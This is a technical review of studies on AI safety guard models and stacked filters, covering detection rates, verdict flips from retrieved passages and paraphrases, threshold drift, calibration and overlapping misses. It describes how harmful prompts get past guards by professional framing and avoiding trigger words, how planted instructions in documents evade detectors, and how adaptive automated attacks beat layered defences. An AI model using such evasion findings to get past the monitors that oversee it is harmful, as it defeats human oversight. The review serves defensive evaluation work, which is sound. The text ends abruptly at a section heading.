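*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful aim as professional work, such as academic research or a corporate security check.

The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that buyers should care more about such gaps than about overall accuracy, and suggests that the IBM model may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

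However, 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A model that allows almost everything is right about nearly all of the 500 harmless public prompts, but the new set has only ten harmless prompts for it to get right. The published totals are enough to estimate recall separately, assuming each model is as accurate on those ten as on harmless prompts overall.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
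|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

Even if the assumption is wrong, the estimates for the new prompts are off by at most about seven points. LlamaGuard-3-8B catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard, however, does perform worse on the new prompts.

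The small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is hard to interpret for another reason. The model refused 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so it presumably gave no usable verdict on the other 38% or so. Young found that in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. A fail-closed stack using this model would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts and 34.3% of the harmless ones.

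### Why did Qwen3Guard do so much worse?

Young suggests that the model may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some labeled by people and some synthetic, which doesn't settle whether the public prompts were among them. A prompt isn't easy just because it is public. Across all ten models, the error rate was about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, which is also public. On five of the new categories, it was 77% to 97%.

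Training data that covers too few styles could have the same effect without any copying. To generate prompts about explosives, Qwen3Guard's developers told a language model to include words like "bomb" and "TNT". They also paired harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. This teaches the model not to react to "make", but it can still tell the two apart by the harmful noun, and the new prompts avoid such words.

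Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of Young's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", and a guard model that allows it is arguably right. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely, but a vendor may have a different policy. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for cases on which policies differ, and its score depends heavily on how an evaluator counts this verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists F1 scores for the 8B model of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat when "controversial" counts as unsafe, and 76.0 and 82.8 when it counts as safe.

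Chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop of 57.2 points. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, which is far smaller than that drop but larger than the IBM model's gap of 6.5 points. But the margin covers only the random choice of prompts. All 145 come from one study, and 75 use only two disguises, research and business, so they can't represent new attacks in general.

I suspect style and labeling explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop, but the study can't separate their effects from the effect of training on the benchmark. An evaluator could rewrite the new prompts as blunt requests, which Qwen3Guard can't have memorized. If it caught them, the disguised wording of the originals would be the likely cause of the drop.

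Which prompts count as new also depends on the model. JailbreakBench is part of Young's public set, but *GuardNet* (2026) uses it as an unseen test for ProtectAI-v2, a detector released before the prompts appeared. ProtectAI-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorization, but ProtectAI-v2 is meant to detect prompt injections and these JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, so the detector may have been given the wrong task.

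### The same query with documents added

Young also ran a paired test, in which five guard models classified all 1,445 prompts under seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young interprets Qwen3Guard's stability as a sign that it understands harm, but the same model missed most of the new prompts, so stability across templates is weak evidence of stability under other changes.

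The usual measure in a paired test is the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes. If, as in McNemar's test, b of the N verdicts change for the worse and c for the better, then

flip rate = (b + c) / N

increase in error rate = (b − c) / N

A guard model can therefore have a high flip rate and the same accuracy as before. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require labels, but splitting it into b and c does.

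She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied guardrails in systems that retrieve documents before answering. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as judges. Each guard classified 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages were harmless, so the correct verdict was still "unsafe".

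Between 3% and 24% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the guard, averaging 10.9%. On average, 72% of the flips were for the worse. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guard, flipped on 24% of the queries. About 90% of those flips were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by about 19 points.

She and colleagues also tested the guards on 54,179 responses from eight language models, changing only whether the guard saw the passages next to the query. This flipped 5% to 15% of the verdicts, with an average of 8.4%. The researchers checked 150 of these flips by hand and judged that 64% made the verdict worse. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on queries but the least stable on responses, so a developer should test a guard on the kind of text it will check.

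A single passage caused most of the flips. With GPT-oss-20B judging responses, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Random passages also caused many flips, and on queries, two of the guards flipped more often with random passages than with relevant ones. Telling the guards to ignore the documents helped only a little, and for four of the five guards it increased the share of query flips that were for the worse.

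Adding passages also makes the input longer, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of length. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) held the length constant by placing the same instructions in either a coherent document or neutral padding. With 600 characters of surrounding text, ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average attack score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the coherent text must have lowered the score.

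On 1,569 harmless queries, She and colleagues found that about 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of these flips were from correct to incorrect. The passages made the guards more likely to answer "safe" on both harmful and harmless queries, which raised the miss rate and lowered the false positive rate. Raising the threshold for blocking would have the same effect, so the verdicts alone don't show whether the guards became worse at distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones.

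To predict the effect on future traffic, a developer also needs to know how often the change occurs. If a fifth of harmful queries came with passages like these, the 19-point rise for Llama Guard 4 would add about four points to its overall miss rate. Other documents, such as medical records or source code, might have a different effect.

### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

A paired test works only if the change leaves the correct verdict the same, which is harder to guarantee for a paraphrase than for an added encyclopedia passage. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used the same language model to reword answers and to check that the meaning was unchanged. In a separate test, over 90% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent were equivalent, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect real changes in meaning. In a cleaner example, using two refusals that people wrote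 and checked, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models and counted an answer as flipped if the guard gave any of its paraphrases the opposite verdict. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped when the guard had confidently rated them safe, compared with 36% to 75% when it had confidently rated them unsafe. The unsafe groups were probably small, since one rate, 35.71%, matches 5 out of 14. These rates aren't comparable with those for added documents, because an answer with more paraphrases has more chances to flip.

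A guard that rates everything safe never flips, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that a guard is good. Pinneri and Louizos saw something close to this when they trained guards to give all paraphrases in a group their average score. The flip rate fell sharply, but the guards rated almost everything as safer and became less accurate on a labeled benchmark. A target that leaned toward the less safe scores in most cases reduced flips while raising accuracy for five of the six models.

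### From prompts to agent traces

A guard model that checks prompts and answers may miss an AI agent's harmful action, because the action may appear only in the agent's trace, the log of its tool calls and their results. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models handle traces and unfamiliar rules. They used ATBench, which contains agent traces, and PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which each supply a policy and require the model to judge whether the behavior violates it.

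The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, has an F1 between 66 and 86 (out of 100) on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses. It scores 9.8 on ATBench, 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench and 56.7 on DynaBench. These three benchmarks also use different cases and rules from the first eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. For example, allowing an action that breaks a particular company's rules may be correct under Qwen3Guard's own policy.

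UniGuard is the same small model after further training on 1,000 public cases. The researchers rewrote each case in several formats, including conversations, agent traces and traces of several agents working together. The training has three components. The first trains the model to classify each version. The second, a contrastive component, makes the model's internal representations of the same case more alike across formats. The third, a calibration component, penalizes the model for being more confident about one version of a case than its performance on the other versions justifies.

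Pham and colleagues trained versions without the contrastive component, without the calibration component, and without either. The table shows F1.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| No contrastive component | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| No calibration component | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
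| Classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |

Removing the contrastive component lowers F1 by 20.5 points on average, but removing both the contrastive and calibration components lowers it by only 13.0. If the calibration component is already absent, removing the contrastive one lowers F1 by 13.5 points. The calibration component itself lowers F1 by 7.5 points when the contrastive component is absent and by only 0.5 when it is present. The 20.5-point drop therefore overstates how much contrastive training adds to classification alone. The table gives one score per version, so random variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

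UniGuard's results are weaker evidence of how it handles new formats than the benchmark names suggest, because its training data already included nearly 6,000 agent traces. Only the log layout was new in ATBench, and only the policies were new in the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues make no claim about unfamiliar tools or kinds of harm. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without false positive rates, because a filter that flagged every case would score 66.7 on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful.

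### Good ranking, bad threshold

Biswas tested whether a threshold chosen on familiar data still works when the data shifts, using ProtectAI-v2, two sizes of PromptGuard 2, and the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed on other data.

The hardest data were documents with a planted instruction that changes the model's task, for example by making it reply in emoji, without mentioning anything harmful. Biswas left out mild instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector would arguably be right to ignore them. The study's planted instructions, which also included scams and misinformation, worked against two live models in 41% and 43% of cases, which shows that many of them are real attacks.

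| Detector | AUC, original data | AUC, planted instructions | Miss rate, planted instructions | False positive rate, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.960 | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 0.942 | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 0.777 | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.882 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |

The judge still ranks most attacks above most harmless documents, but it misses 80.5% of the attacks because their scores fall below the threshold. The other three detectors have lost most of this ranking ability, so moving the threshold doesn't help. When Biswas reset it to allow 1% false positives on the new documents, those three detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the attacks.

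The AUC doesn't quite establish Biswas's conclusion that the judge's only problem is its threshold. If 9% of harmless documents scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUC would be 0.91, but a threshold that allowed 1% false positives would catch no attacks. The judge's false positive rate of 0.1% leaves room to lower the threshold, but Biswas doesn't report how many attacks that would catch.

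The same pattern appears in other detectors. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moves detectors between 20 subject areas. The average AUC falls only slightly, from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas. But a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate gives a median rate of 7% in a new area, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases.

A threshold can also stop working when the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a probe fixed and updates the model whose activations it reads. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the update at least doubled that rate in 10 of 18 main comparisons and cut it by half or more in one, while AUC barely changed. Developers should therefore recheck the probe's threshold after updating the model.

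### Can a later layer trust the scores?

A routed cascade needs scores that reflect how likely an input is to be an attack. Scores are calibrated if, among inputs that score 0.8, about 80% really are attacks. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts N inputs into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b.

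Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even when a detector is failing. On documents with planted scams and misinformation, the larger PromptGuard 2 model had an ECE of 0.062, but when Biswas calculated the error on the attacks alone, it was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an ECE of 60/838, or 0.072, which is almost as good.

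The error on attacks alone is also an incomplete measure of calibration. It is one minus the average score of the attacks, so a detector could reduce it to zero by giving every input a score of 1. It does show why a cascade would fail here, because the attacks the detectors missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, and a cascade would have let them through without review.

Pham and colleagues measured how a shift changes the number of cases that go to review. Using familiar data, they chose a confidence cutoff at which the model would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On the three new benchmarks, the model decided only 34% to 42% of cases without calibration training and would have sent the rest to a person or a stronger model. With calibration training, it decided 73% to 78%. Calibration training would therefore prevent most of the extra review work, a benefit that the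 F1 table doesn't show. The model without calibration training had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, because it decided only the easiest ones.

Developers can test part of how a filter handles new prompts with harmless data alone, though these tests don't measure how many attacks get through. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets a threshold on one harmless collection and measures the false positive rate on another. *Gate AI* (2026) finds a separate threshold for each source that gives the same false positive rate, and reports how widely those thresholds vary.

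Repairing a filter after a shift can require new labels. According to *Available Guardrails* (2026), a developer can reweight existing data to correct for a change in the proportions of different kinds of cases. If similar inputs now have different correct labels, the developer needs new labels.

In live use, false positives are much easier to monitor than misses. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of inputs that a filter blocks is close to its false positive rate, so an operator can see a rise without labeling anything. Missed attacks look like ordinary allowed traffic. When the test data changed from the original set to the planted instructions, the judge's false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, while its miss rate rose from 31.2% to 80.5%. An operator who watched only false positives would have thought the judge had improved.

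## Whether the layers miss the same inputs, on familiar and unfamiliar data

A layer's failure to catch most attacks of a new kind matters less if another layer catches them. How well a filter works on new data therefore depends on both how many inputs each layer misses and which ones. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the layers' misses overlap, one on a fixed set of agent actions and the other under attack.

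### When miss rates multiply

The usual argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one in ten billion cases. If all ten techniques fail in exactly the same cases, harm occurs in 10% of cases, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Their example concerns ways to align AI systems, such as training on human feedback, but the same arithmetic applies to the layers of a filter.

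Most real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. If two layers check the same inputs and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. The first term is the joint miss rate that independence predicts, and the second corrects it.

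Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. The joint miss rate is 1% if ρ is 0, 4.6% if ρ is 0.4, and 10% if ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.4, the stack misses more than four times as many attacks as it would if the layers' misses were independent. The second layer is still useful, since it stops over half of the attacks that the first one misses.

When the miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum is

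ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 50%, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses, even though a correlation of 0.33 looks modest. With three or more layers, the pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them miss the same attack, so an evaluator has to count those cases directly.

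### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database, to test whether the layers' miss rates multiply. A filter should block 560 of these actions. The layers were the 174 rules and four judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and a model recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judges didn't see the actions' written descriptions, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer.

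The table compares two pairs of layers. A layer misses an action if it returns "allow" or "warn". For now, "review" counts as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint misses predicted by independence | Joint misses observed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 7.9 | 7 | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 6.2 | 29 | 0.43 |

Opus alone misses 59 actions. Adding Haiku lowers that to 29, and adding the rules instead lowers it to 7, even though the rules miss more actions than Haiku when each works alone.

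Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The average is the geometric mean g, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂), and the number is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, so n is 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, so n is 1.32. The two judges are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent judges.

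A high n can be misleading when the two miss rates are far apart. Yang also tested a simple blocklist of 50 patterns that misses 85.7% of the harmful actions. If it missed every action that Haiku misses, adding it to Haiku would catch no more harmful actions, yet n would be 1.87. Yang therefore reports the minimum n for each pair, called the floor, and rescales n so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. With "review" counted as a miss, the four pairs that combine rules with a judge score between 0.86 and 1.10 on that scale, and the six pairs of judges score between 0.08 and 0.33.

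The rules and judges may still be somewhat correlated. Yang set a standard in advance for declaring them independent, and none of the four pairs met it. Seven joint misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the rules and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48 equivalent layers.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs of Anthropic models were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.32 layers with "review" counted as a miss, and pairs of a primary judge with a DeepSeek model were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap on a different task, where nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. On one dataset of 1,000 pairs, all nine were wrong on 51, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried as much information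 as 2.2 independent ones. That figure isn't comparable with the number of equivalent layers, because the nine models vote by majority, whereas any layer of a filter can block an action by itself.

Judges can miss the same actions simply because some are harder to recognize. Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other layers the score used and how "review" was counted. The data aren't enough to tell whether the rest comes from something the judges share, such as similar training. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. It explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, but human disagreement may be a poor measure of what language models find hard.

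### Better rules that caught nothing new

Improving one layer may not improve the stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62, or by about 20%, with "review" counted as a miss. But the number of attacks stopped by rules and any three of the judges together did not change.

The new rules blocked 15 more actions in the collection with cloud topics, but these were all cloud actions that all four judges had already blocked. The three-judge stacks missed other kinds of actions, which the new rules didn't match.

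This harmless improvement lowered the number of equivalent layers. On the cloud collection, the value for the rules and Haiku dropped from 1.76 to 1.56. The two layers still missed the same seven actions, but the rule layer's miss rate had fallen, which lowers g and therefore n. The number measures overlap, and a developer who tried to maximize it could prefer a worse layer.

By contrast, the blocklist adds two or three catches to every stack of three judges, despite its miss rate of 85.7%. The full rule layer adds 17 to 28 catches to the same stacks, while a fourth judge adds 0 to 13. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack, because a layer's own accuracy doesn't predict what it adds.

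### What counts as a miss

The GPT-5.5 judge gave 47 "review" verdicts on harmful actions, far more than any other layer. The table lists the five conclusions that depend on whether those verdicts count as catches.

| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or higher |
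| Equivalent layers in pairs that include it | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Catches it adds as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the first column, GPT-5.5 looks like the most accurate judge and the one least correlated with the others, but in the second it is an ordinary judge. The last row covers only the collection that the developers used to patch the rules. In that row, pairs that include GPT-5.5 look stronger when "review" counts as a catch, so the advantage of adding rules is harder to detect.

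The first column applies if a person checks every action marked "review" and always decides correctly, and the second applies if nobody is available and the filter lets undecided actions through. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true value of a "review" verdict probably lies between the two.

### The overlap within each collection

The 560 harmful actions come from three collections: one the developers used to tune the rules, one they used to patch them, and the external one on unfamiliar topics. The next table breaks down the misses of the rules and Opus by collection, again counting "review" as a catch. Yang doesn't list Opus's misses this way, but the published correlations and odds ratios are enough to calculate them.

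| Collection | Harmful actions | Rules miss | Opus misses | Both miss | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 129 | 8 (6.2%) | 11 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Used to patch the rules | 344 | 21 (6.1%) | 47 | 6 | 2.9 |
| External | 87 | 46 (52.9%) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | 560 | 75 (13.4%) | 59 | 7 | 7.9 |

The predictions for the three collections add up to 4.1 joint misses, while the prediction for the pooled data is 7.9. The pooled prediction is higher because it does not account for which collection each miss is in. Most of the rule layer's misses are in the external collection, where Opus misses only one action, and most of Opus's misses are in the collection used to patch the rules.

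The seven observed joint misses therefore match the pooled prediction almost exactly but exceed the prediction made within collections. The pattern is the same for Haiku, with nine joint misses against 5.5 predicted within collections. Neither excess is statistically significant. Still, rules and judges appear independent partly because the three collections are mixed, so a filter that mostly handles one kind of traffic might benefit less from combining rules with judges.

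The external result for Opus should be treated with some caution because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests meant for Opus 5, including 79% of those about harmful external actions and 32% of those about harmful actions in the tuning collection. Haiku, whose version stayed the same throughout, missed only four of the 87 external actions, two of which the rules also missed. The external actions may also be unusually easy for judges to classify, because a language model wrote them and the developers kept only those whose labels a person confirmed.

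The rules' and judges' misses overlapped more on data from another team. Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands from the public benchmark RedCode-Exec. Counting "review" as a miss, the rules missed 77% of the commands and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On the scale from complete overlap to independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49. Pairs of judges overlapped even more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19.

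Changing the model versions affected the miss rates much more than the overlap between layers' misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and not with the rules' misses. A developer may therefore be able to rely on this pattern of overlap for longer than on any layer's measured miss rate.

### Seven layers under attack

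Yang's actions were fixed in advance, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used automated attacks that adjusted to each defence. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Three layers were trained classifiers (a guard model and two probes). Two looked for unusual text, one added a prompt encouraging the model to refuse, and one ran several slightly altered copies of the input and took a majority vote.

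They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerable requests.** The attacker tailors a separate prompt to each layer. The measurement shows whether the same harmful requests succeed against both layers, even though the prompts differ.
- **Joint misses on the same prompt.** Both layers check one prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for the joint miss rate.
- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker targets all the layers together, as in actual use.

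None of these determines the others. For example, two layers could both be vulnerable on a request for malware while each catches the prompt that defeats the other. Their correlation on requests would then be high, but together they would catch both prompts.

For shared vulnerable requests, the correlations among the 15 pairs of layers without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These are not clear evidence of overlap between the layers, because no pair was distinguishable from a control with no added layers. For that control, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked undefended Vicuna three times, and the results had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest pair exceeded this average by only 0.026, while the control's three estimates differed from one another by up to 0.094.

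Layers can miss the same requests simply because some requests are harder to block than others. Suppose half the requests get past each layer 90% of the time and the other half get past 10% of the time. Even if the layers fail independently within each half, 41% of all requests get past both, compared with the 25% predicted from their overall miss rates, and the correlation ρ is 0.64. In the actual data, adjusting for how often each request succeeded against undefended Vicuna reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

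The comparison can reveal little about shared weaknesses. Most of the layers barely affected the attack, so correlations between them mostly reflect the underlying model. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests without added layers and on 72% to 75% with each of five layers. The majority vote reduced the success rate to 65%, and only the guard model made a large difference, reducing it to 3%.

In the test on shared prompts, the likelihood filter (which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability) and one of the probes blocked none of 800 attack prompts. Their misses therefore had a correlation of 1, as would those of any two layers that were switched off. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison to show whether a layer changes the outcome.

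A layer can also block many prompts without preventing many successful attacks. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Yet the outcomes with and without it had a correlation of 0.965, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

### What happened when the layers ran together

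The assembled stack of six layers, without the guard model, let through attacks on 57% of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which separate attacks had defeated every layer. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six layers gives about 14%, which is far too low, partly because the model's own refusals lower each rate and so are counted six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the layers, but chance could also explain much of it. An automated attack that succeeds on a request in one run can fail in the next, so requiring success in six separate runs excludes some requests on which a single attack on the whole stack would succeed. For example, by the joint miss formula, two attacks on the undefended model, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed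 on only 67% of requests. The researchers predicted about the same rate for three of the pairs they assembled, whose layers had little effect, but the measured rates were 72% to 76%.

The interactions are much clearer on harmless requests. When each of the seven layers ran alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions and the majority vote changes its input, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

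The guard model's performance also depended on the kind of attack. A second automated method succeeded against it on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the original method, while using about a thirtieth as many attempts. The second method did worse against every other layer. A developer who tested with only the original method would greatly overestimate how well the guard model blocks attacks.

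These results cover two small, older models and one benchmark of harmful requests. On Llama-2, attacks on the undefended model succeeded so rarely that the correlations between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to serve as a control. The automated grader also made errors, and one researcher checked 618 difficult or sampled responses by hand. When those labels were used where available, no pair of layers that excluded the guard model had a correlation above the control.

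### Removing each layer on each dataset

Ablation and distribution-shift tests answer more when a developer combines them. The combined test runs the full stack and each version with one layer removed on every dataset, keeping all thresholds fixed. If v_d(S) is the number of attacks that the layers in S catch on dataset d, and N is the full set of layers, the loss from removing layer i is

L_i(d) = v_d(N) − v_d(N without i)

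The change in that layer's contribution between the original and new data is L_i(new) − L_i(original).

In the three-layer example from "Removing one layer at a time", A and B catch the same 60 of the 100 attacks and C catches 20 others. When the attacks are reworded, B catches 50 and A catches only 5, all of which B also catches. C still catches 20 that the other two miss.

| Layers running | Original attacks caught | Loss from removal | Reworded attacks caught | Loss from removal |
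|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 80 | | 70 | |
| B and C (A removed) | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| A and C (B removed) | 80 | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| A and B (C removed) | 60 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

In the first row, the full stack catches only ten fewer attacks after rewording. The drop is small because B still catches most of the reworded attacks. The row without B shows that A fails almost completely on them. On the original attacks, a developer could remove either A or B without reducing the number caught. If B used more compute and the developer removed it for that reason, the filter would catch only 25 reworded attacks.

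Removing A causes no loss in either column, so that test doesn't show that A has deteriorated either. When each layer is run alone, A's catches fall from 60 to 5. A developer should include those runs even when only deciding which layer to remove.

The correlation between two layers' misses can fall even when those misses still overlap completely. A and B miss exactly the same original attacks, so ρ is 1. On the reworded attacks, ρ falls to 0.23 and the number of multiplication-equivalent layers rises from 1 to 1.86, although A still catches nothing that B misses. Both changes come entirely from the wider gap between the layers' miss rates, and both new values are exactly what complete overlap produces at those rates. An evaluator needs to report the maximum correlation and the floor alongside these values, because otherwise the layers appear to have become more diverse.

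Yang's data provide a real example with two layers. In a stack of just the rules and Opus, these are the catches lost when either is removed:

| Collection | Lost without the rules | Lost without Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 8 of 129 (6.2%) |
| Used to patch the rules | 41 of 344 (11.9%) | 15 of 344 (4.4%) |
| External | 0 of 87 | 45 of 87 (51.7%) |

On the external collection, the rules add nothing and Opus stops more than half of the harmful actions. A developer who had only the second collection would instead conclude that the rules contribute more than Opus.

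The datasets should differ in ways that matter for the filter's intended use, such as topic, format or type of attack. The developer needs to leave the test dataset out of the training data for any trained layer. The developer also needs a matching table for harmless inputs, because the share of harmless inputs a layer blocks can change as much as the share of harmful inputs it catches. One of the probes around Vicuna, with a threshold set to block about 1% of general instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the main benchmark.

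In a routed cascade, the developer also has to specify how to handle the inputs that the removed layer would have received, and should add runs that give all of those inputs the same verdict. The earlier layers may send the layer a different mix of inputs on each dataset, and that mix limits what the layer can add, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed with BARBICAN. Without the added runs, the measured effect of removing the layer could reflect the rule for undecided inputs on one dataset and the layer's verdicts on another.

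### How many cases the table needs

Large changes can be detected with few attacks. Twenty original and twenty reworded attacks would usually be enough to show that removing B loses no catches on one set and about 45% of them on the other. Smaller changes require far more data. If the loss from removing a layer rises from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 attacks in each dataset for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. This assumes that the attacks in the two datasets are unrelated. If one dataset contains reworded versions of the other's attacks, the developer can compare each pair and may need fewer.

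A zero in the table doesn't prove that a layer is redundant. If removing A loses no catches on 100 attacks, the true loss could still be as high as about 3%, because the 95% upper limit after zero losses in n attacks is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks with no losses.

Joint misses are harder to study because they are rare. If the rules and Opus missed inputs independently, they would both miss 1.4% of harmful cases. To detect that the true rate is twice as high, a developer needs roughly 700 harmful cases in each dataset. Yang's external collection has only 87, and its intervals for every pairing of the rules with a judge overlap those for every pair of judges.

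The number of datasets also matters, because thousands of attacks from one source still represent only one kind of shift. A table with four layers and six datasets contains 24 losses, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if no layer had any effect. The developer can correct for this statistically or choose the most important comparisons before running the test.

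### What the table can't show about attackers

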